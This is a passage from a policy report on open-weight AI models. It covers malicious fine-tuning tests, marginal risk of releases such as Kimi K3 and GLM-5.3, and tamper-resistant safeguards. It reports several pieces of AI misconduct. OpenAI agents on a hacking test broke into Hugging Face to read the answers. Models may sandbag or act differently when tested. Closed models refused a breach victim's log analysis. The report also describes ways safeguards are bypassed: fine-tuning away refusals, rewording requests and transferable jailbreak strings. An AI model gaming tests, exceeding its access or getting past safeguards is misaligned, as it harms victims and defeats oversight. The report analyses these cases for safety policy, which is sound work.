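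The method that best removed the knowledge while preserving general ability cut the score on a multiple-choice biology test from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, so a tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack brought it back to 66%. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 weight updates and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single update raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

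Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied prompt attacks that most of the research team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat them on 60. A fine-tuning test can therefore give a cautious estimate of how well a model will resist untried prompts, which makes it useful for closed models as well. Fine-tuning also took less computation than the strongest prompt attacks. The study's main weakness is that every version came from the same small Llama model, and larger models or other families may behave differently.

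### Matching the tests to the risk

A test like OpenAI's needs specialists, private data and a great deal of computing power, so requiring one for every small model on a public website would be wasteful. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) considers how much testing a regulator can reasonably require under European Union law. A required test must meet three conditions: it provides useful information about the risk, no equally informative test is less burdensome, and its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

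In practice, this means starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Their example is a model that might find and exploit unknown software flaws. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of three tests, gives the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but passing is only weak evidence that it would succeed. BountyBench is closer to the conditions security professionals work in but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym, apparently the most expensive, uses a larger and more varied set of flaws.

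A similar sequence would suit open-weight models, as long as the developer removes the refusals first. Removing them costs little compared with training a capable model, so developers have little excuse for skipping this step. They could then limit specialist training for harm to models that do well once they stop refusing. Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how an open model compares with closed ones. They say a model that surpasses the best closed models should face the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one that only equals them needs standard tests.

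Low-effort initial tests can understate what a model can do, so Mougan and colleagues require a model to fail "convincingly and unambiguously" before testers rule out a risk. In the Japanese tests, for example, GLM-5.3 first scored near zero, but its score rose sharply once the testers corrected their settings.

Few developers adjust their testing to the risks of open release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) set out four approaches to proportional testing and checked 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family satisfied all four, and most satisfied none.

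### Where worst-case tests fall short

An attacker may have better data than the developer. OpenAI's hacking puzzles covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Its tools were also fairly basic, and other researchers have had better results with systems that divide the work among several AI agents. OpenAI also didn't try restoring the dangerous biology material it had filtered out of the original training data. It thought this might not help an attacker quickly, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training had not reduced biology data in the same way. But OpenAI inferred this from a comparison, and it lists further pre-training among the things that might have raised the scores.

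A bigger problem is that a worst-case test shows only the worst that the developer could manage at the time, and later methods may achieve more. OpenAI's extra training in hacking achieved almost nothing in 2025, partly because gpt-oss had already been through extensive general training. A year later, Z.ai used post-training alone to turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, which was far better at hacking. A test with 264 puzzles could not have predicted that improvement.

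Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers often leave the attacker undefined, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare. Zhang proposes that they specify six things in advance: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI specified skill and money better than most developers, but it set no limit on the attacker's time. Stating these assumptions would at least help readers see when a result no longer holds, for instance because computing has become cheap enough for a poorer group to do what only a rich one could before.

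Tse and colleagues warn that the most capable models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves more cautiously during a test, or deliberately does badly, would look safer than it is. Fine-tuning probably reduces this problem because it directly rewards the model for succeeding at the task, but only for tasks the developer thought to include.

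A test that finds a dangerous capability is therefore much more informative than one that finds none. If a developer's own fine-tuned model can build a working attack, outsiders with the weights can almost certainly get it to do the same, and they may find a way even if the developer didn't. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

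### Which developers publish such tests

Developers still rarely publish worst-case tests. Dombrowski and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta and Alibaba appeared to have tested their models only with safeguards in place, and that DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the leading open-weight models, gpt-oss was the only one whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. Developers have since reported more limited tests of this kind for Inkling and Apertus 1.5.

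Other recent releases came with less evidence about the worst case. Z.ai published no test results on hacking or safeguards with GLM-5.2. Mistral reported refusal rates for Large 4, which are useful to companies that will run the model unchanged but don't show what a copy would do once its refusals were removed.

Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is harder to judge. Amazon compares it to other models on 12 tests of programming, science and office work, none of which measures what the model can do for an attacker once its refusals are removed. Amazon may still have tested for this, since the comparison is meant to attract customers and developers usually publish safety results in a separate model card.

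## Measuring the risk that a release adds

A malicious fine-tuning test estimates what an attacker could do with a model, but the attacker may already be able to do much of it with a search engine, another company's open-weight model or an account on a closed service. Marginal risk is the part that the release adds:

marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes − risk if it does not

OpenAI relied on this comparison when it published gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines Lab did the same with Inkling. The risk with the release and the risk without it are both hard to determine. Before release, the developer has to estimate both. Afterwards, the case without the release remains hypothetical, and people still disagree about what attackers would have used instead.

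### From a named threat to an estimate

Kapoor and colleagues adapt their method from threat modelling in computer security, in which analysts set out who might attack a system, how, and against which defences. They give six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, by what method and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, which may be technical (spam filters) or legal (laws against distributing abuse images).
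4. Look for evidence that open models add harm which those defences don't stop.
5. Judge how easily people could build new defences, some of which may use open models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They worked through two threats as of early 2024 and got opposite answers.

| | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
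| Likely users | Lone hackers, small groups, states | Individuals and online groups |
| Harm without open models | Attackers already had free automated tools | Photo editing and face-swapping; one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, owners running the same tools first | Platforms can take images down, but the software is everywhere |
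| What open models added | No known case of successful malicious use | Models tuned to depict a particular person, easy for non-experts to use |
| New defences | Promising, since defenders can use AI too and know their own systems | Hard, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Marginal risk | Low | Considerable |

Both threats involve weights that nobody can recall or monitor, yet the added risk was judged low for one and considerable for the other. It therefore makes little sense to treat the risk of open models as a single quantity. Even within computer security, Kapoor and colleagues treat finding flaws and writing malicious software as separate threats, and complain that researchers often lump them together.

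The low rating for software flaws is now harder to defend. It rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. GLM-5.3's working attacks on Firefox cast serious doubt on both. The method allows for this by requiring analysts to write down such assumptions so that others can see when they fail. But estimates of marginal risk go out of date quickly, so a developer can't cite one from two years ago.

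Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their steps and found six incomplete. For instance, work on biological weapons had shown that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was on the internet. An incomplete study leaves open whether the risk is high or low, so a developer that wants to publish a model has as much reason as a critic to find out.

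Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method covers only threats that somebody has thought of, and that it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of publishing the weights. A low estimate of added risk therefore supports a release but doesn't settle the decision.

### The American report of 2024 and what followed

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, built its July 2024 report on open weights around the same idea. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines or smaller models, and greater than the risk from weights already published.

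NTIA found it difficult to show that any risk met all three. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence strong enough to justify restricting a release might arrive only after that release. In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) called for monitoring open models without restricting them. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists what the monitoring was to include, such as measuring how long open models take to gain the capabilities of leading closed ones, and setting benchmarks that could trigger action. Limits on access remained possible if evidence later supported them.

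The report also warned that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another. This is sensible, but it is in tension with the third condition, under which a second unsafe model of equal ability adds no risk.

Two years later, federal policy still treats open models more lightly. On 4 August 2026 the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing new models before release that excludes American open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which draws on American press reports. Submission is voluntary and covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. An exempt open model could face review later if its abilities jump. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) adds that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning.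 *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found procurement bans on Chinese models but no general prohibition as of mid-October.

The exemption is defensible if the concern is new capabilities, because American open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones. But it directs testing toward models that developers can still correct after release, so it is much harder to defend if the concern is capabilities that nobody can control.

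### Kimi K3 between its launch and its weights

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, while the model was still only a hosted service. CAISI had published its findings on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 after their weights were released.

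The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models, safeguards off |
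|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Tasks where the model ran code of its choice (full code execution), out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Whole network attack completed, in ten attempts | None reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The 76% figure comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and the zero for GLM-5.2 comes from The Decoder.

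The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it initial access and directed it to attack. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. But a real company would be harder to attack than the simulated network, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a built-in route to the end.

TechInformed points out that the steps are unequal, because later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. K3 was therefore probably further behind the leaders than the step counts of 17 and 28.5 suggest.

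The evidence was limited in other ways. Moonshot's hosting arrangements restricted the tests the institutes could run, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rested on ExploitBench alone. Repeat measurements on that benchmark also differ. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% earlier that month, compared with 24% here, a difference about a third the size of K3's apparent gain. The institutes also tested the model as Moonshot served it, so they couldn't measure what someone with the weights might add by further training.

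### Three baselines for the same model

Suppose Moonshot had asked in late July how much risk K3's weights would add. The same test results support at least three answers.

K3 scored eight points higher overall on ExploitBench than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model, though neither model achieved full code execution in any attempt. K3 also completed six more steps of the network attack and finished the whole attack once, which the institutes had previously reported only for closed models. K3 therefore gives little extra help to an attacker who wants a browser exploit, but it gives significant help to one who is already inside a small company's network.

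The headlines reported that K3 was far behind the best closed models. That gap is less reassuring than it seems, because the institutes had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, and hardly anyone outside the companies can use them in that state. Marginal risk should be measured against what an attacker can get from a closed model with its filters, monitoring and account bans working, which the assessment didn't test.

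A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing figure. Let q be the share of attack attempts that get past a closed provider's controls. The best closed model completed the network attack in seven attempts out of ten and K3 in one, so the two are equally useful when

0.7 × q = 0.1, or q ≈ 14%

If more than about one attempt in seven gets past the closed model's safeguards, that model is still the better tool for this attacker, and K3's weights add little. If almost none do, the weights add nearly all of K3's capabilities beyond those GLM-5.2 already offered. The threshold is very uncertain, because one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. The calculation also leaves out the chance of being caught, which matters on a closed service but hardly at all on a private machine.

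Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is safe when using it as a baseline, and the espionage campaign that used Claude Code is a good reason to heed this warning. Publishing a model's weights could also make the safeguards on closed models less effective. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

K3 looks most dangerous when the baseline is no AI. A novice presumably could not have completed any of the network attack unaided, and an expert would have needed about 20 hours. This is the right comparison for deciding how well companies should defend themselves, but it is a poor guide to whether Moonshot should release K3, because GLM-5.2 was already available to download and could do part of the same work.

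The most defensible baseline for a release decision seems to be the best tool that a particular attacker can actually get, which differs between attackers. A state hacking group may be able to trick a closed model for weeks, while a teenager may lose the account on the first day. By this measure, K3 added moderate risk from criminals whom closed services would have stopped, and little from people who could already misuse a stronger model.

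A new model can also add risk by being cheaper than existing ones, even if it is no more capable. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help much less if the model gets stuck at the same step every time, but for easier jobs, such as scanning many small targets, a cheap, mediocre model may be more dangerous than a better, more expensive one.

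### How small increases add up

Bengio and colleagues point out that increases in risk can compound over successive releases even if each one looks acceptable by itself. They cite a 2025 workshop paper by Alaga and Chen on the choice of baselines. If the initial level of risk is R₀ and each release is riskier than the last by a fraction g, the level after n releases is

Rₙ = R₀ × (1 + g)ⁿ

With g at 5%, ten releases raise the level by 63%, since 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63. The fifteenth release brings it to more than double the original, and the twentieth to 2.65 times the original. Every developer can truthfully report that its model added only 5% to what was already available. A rule that permits any release adding less than 5% therefore sets no limit on the total, and the faster companies publish, the faster the total grows. A company could also divide one large step into several small ones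 to stay within the rule.

Recent steps have been much larger than 5%. In the institutes' tests, the best ExploitBench score for an open-weight model rose from 24% with GLM-5.2 in June to 32% with K3 in July. CAISI then measured about 61% for GLM-5.3, which came out at the end of August. K3 gained eight points over the previous best model and GLM-5.3 gained about 29, for a total of about 37 points in under three months. A benchmark score doesn't measure harm, and the test settings may have differed, but the baseline clearly rose a lot.

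A baseline tied to the best closed model can completely hide growth in the risk from open models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held since July, when it was four to seven months. By then, anyone could download a model comparable to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June under tight restrictions, but someone who looked only at the gap would see no added risk.

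The December tests used new simulated networks with stronger security. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that, on a small company network, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three attempts out of ten and Mythos 5 in two. With so few attempts, that difference is not meaningful. K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version, which Mythos 5 narrowly failed to complete. Neither finished the hardest network, though two newer closed models from OpenAI had. Each of K3.1 Pro's successes cost about $42, and the model refused none of the tasks. As before, nobody was defending the networks.

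K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, so the July assessment had measured the same base model at an earlier stage. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported in October that Moonshot had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability before publishing the weights. The model may have been even stronger before the reduction, but afterwards it still matched a model that Anthropic thought too dangerous to offer freely.

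One way to address accumulation is to compare every release with a fixed baseline, such as the open models of January 2026. Small increases would then add up in the measurement instead of being absorbed into a rising baseline. But this method attributes the whole increase since that date to the latest release. The tenth developer in the 5% sequence would be assigned a 63% increase, although keeping its own model closed would prevent only a small part of it.

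Another reply is to review the total periodically, as NTIA proposed when it recommended tracking the gap and acting if necessary. AISI's repeated tests are part of such a review. Martin also quotes a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the abilities of today's best closed models are "likely to become available in open weight models in 2027". A review can take account of releases by every company, which no single developer can do. But it works only if somebody has the power to act on the findings, and it comes too late to prevent the releases that caused the increase.

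Defenders can reply that total risk need not grow, because defences improve too. If better security cut the risk by 3% between releases, ten steps of 5% would raise it by about 20% instead of 63%. This is a good argument for patching software quickly, but anyone who relies on it should measure the improvement, since it's easy to assume a rate of progress that small companies and hospitals don't achieve.

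Fixed and moving baselines work best together. Comparing a release with what is available today shows how much one developer could reduce risk by holding back. Comparing it with what was available on a fixed date shows whether releases have together added enough risk to need a common limit.

### Recorded misuse and laboratory results

The clearest record of harm from open models concerns sexual images. By early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues could cite vast numbers of fake intimate images made with open image generators, as well as several incidents with identifiable victims. Modified open-weight models have since been found to be the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. These harms meet the marginal test unusually well because open models made such images easier to produce than older tools did.

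The public evidence on hacking mostly shows intent. Axios reported that within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its refusals. Some had got the model to explain how to bypass its own limits, and others had told it that they wanted to protect their company from attack. A ransomware analyst told Axios that criminals who used to buy malicious chatbots or stolen access to closed models could now build their own chatbots from the downloaded model.

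None of this is a confirmed break-in. In the same article, a security consultant who had been following the forums said that much of the AI-generated attack software researchers had found in use was not very good, and that criminals did not yet have the skill to match their ambitions. That was in June, before stronger models came out in the autumn, so it may no longer be true.

The most alarming findings about hacking come from laboratory tests, including the simulated networks, ExploitBench and Epoch AI's experiment on Firefox. These tests show what a model can do when competent researchers set the task, provide the tools and pay for the computing, but not how many criminals would make the effort or how often a target's defences would stop them. The evidence on biological weapons is even further from real-world use, since OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss consisted of written questions.

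Bengio and colleagues find that criminal uses of AI-generated content, such as fraud and blackmail, are well documented in individual cases, but that there is limited systematic data on how common and severe they are. The same applies to closed models, though their developers have records to search.

### What nobody can observe

Developers have no usage records for open models that people run on private hardware. Hosting companies could share signs of abuse with developers, but a careful criminal can avoid those companies.

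Victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used, because phishing emails and malicious code rarely carry reliable evidence of it. Kapoor and colleagues looked at criminal markets for tools advertised as finding software flaws automatically, and couldn't tell whether the tools used open models.

This skews the record, since a campaign like the one run with Claude Code would probably have been recorded as an ordinary break-in if the hackers had used GLM-5.3. The small number of confirmed attacks with open models is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, though it isn't evidence that they are common.

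Even a confirmed case of misuse would not measure marginal risk. If the police found a copy of K3.1 Pro on a hacker's computer, they could prove that the hacker had used it, but not that the attack would have failed without it. The closest substitute is an uplift study, in which researchers give one group a model and another only baseline tools, then compare how well they do. The baseline can be a web search or last year's best open model, depending on which comparison matters for the release decision. These studies measure only what people can do when asked, not how many would try.

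## What open weights make possible and closed release prevents

A release decision involves more than the added risk of publishing the weights. Keeping them closed also hinders people who would have studied, checked or adapted the model. A developer can support some of this work through generous API access, but the rest requires the weights themselves.

### Studying how a model works

An ordinary API takes in text and returns text. To find out why a model gave a particular answer, a researcher has to record the activity inside the network, alter it and see what changes, which generally requires the weights. Researchers used this method to find that refusal often depends on one pattern of internal activity. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) give the example of Gemma Scope, a set of tools that break the activity of Google's open Gemma 2 model into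 parts that people can interpret more easily. They add that the probabilities behind a model's output are also useful. Some closed services don't provide them, so outsiders can't calculate standard measures of how well a model separates harmful text from harmless text.

Researchers also need to be able to repeat experiments. Closed developers regularly retire old models, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, and nobody outside the company can then rerun a study that used one. Safeguards can also block legitimate research. One group simulating human behaviour needed a model that would produce toxic speech, as real people do, and most closed services would have suppressed that speech.

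A closed developer could fix much of this by giving researchers and auditors deeper access suited to their work while keeping the weights private, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) proposes. But the developer would then choose who studies its product and which questions they can ask. Open weights are not always enough either, because tracing a bias to its source requires the training data, which most open-weight developers don't release. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) calls for fully open-source models for this kind of work.

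### Checking what developers claim

Someone with a copy of the weights can test a model without the developer's permission and be sure that it hasn't changed since the last test. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 this way, but had to accept Moonshot's limits when it tested the hosted Kimi K3. Kapoor and colleagues think independent testing matters most for groups that developers tend to overlook, whose members have often found harms that the makers of earlier technologies missed.

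Closed developers give some outsiders special access, but they choose who gets it. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that some providers offer this access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. The public can't know how dangerous a model is unless someone independent studies attacks.

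Outsiders can't use published weights to check many other claims, such as those about where the training data came from, how the company treated the workers who labelled it, or what people use the model for.

### Private use, small languages and specialised trades

A bank that runs its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't have to rely on any promise by a closed provider not to keep its data. Kapoor and colleagues note that providers' practices on storing and sharing data are not always transparent. The bank's copy also works without an internet connection.

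An open-weight model also keeps working if the provider changes its plans or is forced to withdraw it. In June 2026 the American government effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for a time, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Nobody could have recalled a model already on customers' machines. This is why releasing a dangerous model is so serious, but it is an advantage for a company that has built its business on a harmless one.

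Adaptation is especially important for small languages and specialised trades. A global developer has little commercial reason to perfect its model for a language with few paying speakers, but a university where the language is spoken can adapt the model itself if it has the weights. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2023 project that did this for Thai. Fine-tuning through a provider's service can achieve some of the same results, but it tends to cost more and allows only the methods the provider supports.

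The provider of a closed model also decides which outputs to allow. A charity for abuse survivors may need frank discussion of violence, which a general-purpose safeguard may block. With open weights, the charity can decide for itself what to allow, but everyone else can also set their own limits.

Open developers don't see how people use their models, so they lose the feedback that closed companies use to improve theirs. Heavy customisation also splits users among many versions, which makes it harder to spread costs. These disadvantages may partly explain why the best closed models stay ahead.

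### Competition and control by a few firms

Any company with enough hardware can host an open-weight model, so hosts compete on price, whereas only the developer and its chosen partners can sell access to a closed one. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, told Forlini that such models could "apply some price pressure".

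Kapoor and colleagues also expect open models to make failures less uniform, because users can adapt them in different ways. They compare dependence on a single model to the reliance on Intel and ARM chips that made the Spectre and Meltdown flaws widespread. This benefit seems weaker than the effect on prices, because adapted models inherit many of their base model's faults.

The most important argument for open weights may be that they limit the concentration of power. If AI does a large share of the world's work, whoever controls the few best models can set terms for everyone else. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, questioned leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies when he spoke to Hall. Stoica also co-founded Databricks, which has signed an industry letter in favour of open weights. Seger and colleagues would rather involve the public in decisions about AI, but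 a company or government can withdraw from such an arrangement, while nobody can withdraw published weights.

The protection covers only models already released, because a company must still be able to afford to train the next one and be willing to give it away. Hedlin reports that some open-weight developers struggle to raise capital because investors see less profit in a free product. If the few companies that publish large models stopped, the public would keep the old models but gradually fall behind.

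### How Hugging Face investigated a break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, which were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, broke into Hugging Face to read the answers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers, collected login credentials, and moved through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. The company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort real warnings from noise, detected the intrusion.

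The agents left more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face wanted AI to read the whole log and identify which credentials the agents had touched and which activity was a decoy. Its staff first tried Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out.

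The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. The stolen credentials in the log also never left the company. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it still didn't know which model had attacked it.

The opposite failure occurred the month before. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies while posing as an authorised security tester. The two models flagged ten violations in total across more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker got past them by rewording the requests. The two cases involved different model versions, so comparing them does not provide a measurement. In both, however, closed services had to judge the text without knowing the user's purpose, which led them to block a victim in one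 case and assist an attacker in the other.

### Would vetted access have been enough?

Programmes that loosen safeguards for vetted defenders would prevent the refusals, provided the victim had joined before the attack. A company that applies while intruders are moving through its network is probably too late. Hugging Face similarly advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines.

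Even with vetted access, Hugging Face would have had to send the log, including working credentials, to an outside company. If it had chosen OpenAI, it would have been sending them to the company whose agents had attacked it. A victim in that position can keep such data in-house by running its own copy of an open model, which no access programme can offer.

The incident is weaker evidence for publishing the most dangerous models. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind closed models at hacking but was still good enough to read the logs. Nothing in the case suggests that the investigators needed a model as good at building attacks as GLM-5.3. Analysis and attack skills probably overlap, but a developer could try to publish a model that is strong at analysis and weaker at attack.

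Hardware also limits who can follow Hugging Face's example, since a small business is unlikely to have machines that can run a model of this size. A vetted account on a closed service may be more realistic for such a business. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### The companies and their interests

The case for open weights became a public campaign in late July, after reports that American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter that Stoica's company signed, appeared on 24 July. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will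 use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

Three days later, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group building shared tools to secure AI systems. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, Nvidia asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and says the world needs both open and closed models. It cites the Hugging Face investigation as proof that defenders need frontier open systems. That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, and Nvidia leaves out Hugging Face's own caveat.

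Nvidia sells the chips that all these models run on, so it profits when more companies run their own models. In September it also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, for $12.93 billion, as reported in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* adds that Nvidia warned that government limits on open or Chinese models could hurt the business. Among the other signatories, Replit builds on other companies' models and would like them to be cheaper, and cloud companies can charge for hosting them.

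Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a statement Anthropic published. He opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with tighter limits on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation. He also disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

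Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open ones could force its prices down. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The limits on chips and distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors. The testing rule doesn't single out open developers, but it would probably burden them more, because a closed company whose model fails can add server-side filters and try again, while an open one has few safeguards that survive release. Amodei nevertheless argued against a ban, which he acknowledged would protect American AI companies from competition.

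Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has been friendlier to open models. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, he told Fortune (2025) that open models were "complementary to the other products that we release". In July 2026 he told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", though Forlini notes that he did not directly oppose a ban. In September he said that any AI slowdown should apply to companies with computers costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and not to open-source models or hobby projects, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI总裁布罗克曼：AI“减速”应聚焦前沿模型* (2026).

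That exemption made more sense when open models were small. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 its hacking ability through post-training, presumably with computers on a much smaller scale. OpenAI still earns most of its money from closed models, but Forlini suggests it may worry about a government deciding which models companies can offer. OpenAI had recently had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol.

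With so much money at stake on both sides, it helps to hear from people who don't sell models or chips. Elizabeth Seger, now director of digital policy at the British think tank Demos, led the 2023 paper on alternatives to open release. She and her colleagues accept that openness has greatly benefited most software and AI so far, but they expect some highly capable models to be too risky to publish, at least until society can cope with them. François and colleagues, reporting on a meeting of more than 45 specialists, conclude that openness can make AI safer by allowing independent scrutiny and more varied oversight. Several contributors to that paper work for companies that publish weights, including Meta and Mistral, so it is only partly independent.

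### The comparison with open-source software

Supporters of open weights often point to open-source software, which now runs much of the internet. Anyone can read the code, so many people can find and repair its faults. The signatories of the July letter expect the same of models, but a weights file differs from a program in how people can read it, find its faults and repair them.

| | Open-source program | Open-weight model |
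|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can read | Instructions that people wrote | Billions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret |
| Finding a fault | Trace it to particular lines | See it in tests, often without learning the cause |
| Repairing it | Change those lines | Train or edit the model again, with possible side effects |
| Spreading the repair | Users install an update | Users replace their copy and redo any fine-tuning |

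Software users neglect updates too, but they usually have a reason to install them, because the fault endangers their own machines. Seger and colleagues point out that people who misuse a model have no such reason to update it. This difference is the most serious weakness in the comparison between software and models, since better tools for reading or repairing weights wouldn't change it.

Open weights can also expose faults in other models. Seger and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to search for strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Defenders learned of the weakness from this research, but attackers could use it before anyone had a reliable fix.

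The comparison holds much better for the software around a model. Filters, programs that run agents and file formats are ordinary code, which people can inspect and patch. Hugging Face's Safetensors format, for instance, lets people load a weights file without risking that it will run hidden code. The faults that let OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face were also in ordinary code, and the company closed them within days.

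Published security tools are a closer parallel to models that can hack than software in general is. François and colleagues quote the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which reports a broad consensus that publishing such tools helps defenders more than it harms them, partly because attackers would get them anyway. A capable model differs from these tools because it can do much of an attacker's work, so people with less skill can use it. But defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws, sometimes within hours.

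Defenders don't have that chance in biology. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if everything went well. A good record in software security is therefore little reason to publish a model that could help with biological weapons.

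## Safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning

A developer that wants to publish a model without its dangerous knowledge can try training the model as usual and then making that knowledge hard to restore, or keeping the relevant material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Both approaches aim for tamper resistance, meaning the safeguard still works after someone retrains or edits the weights. Neither can withstand unlimited retraining, so the aim is to make defeating the safeguard take a lot of work.

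### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer first suppresses the dangerous knowledge with a simpler technique, then runs two nested loops of training:

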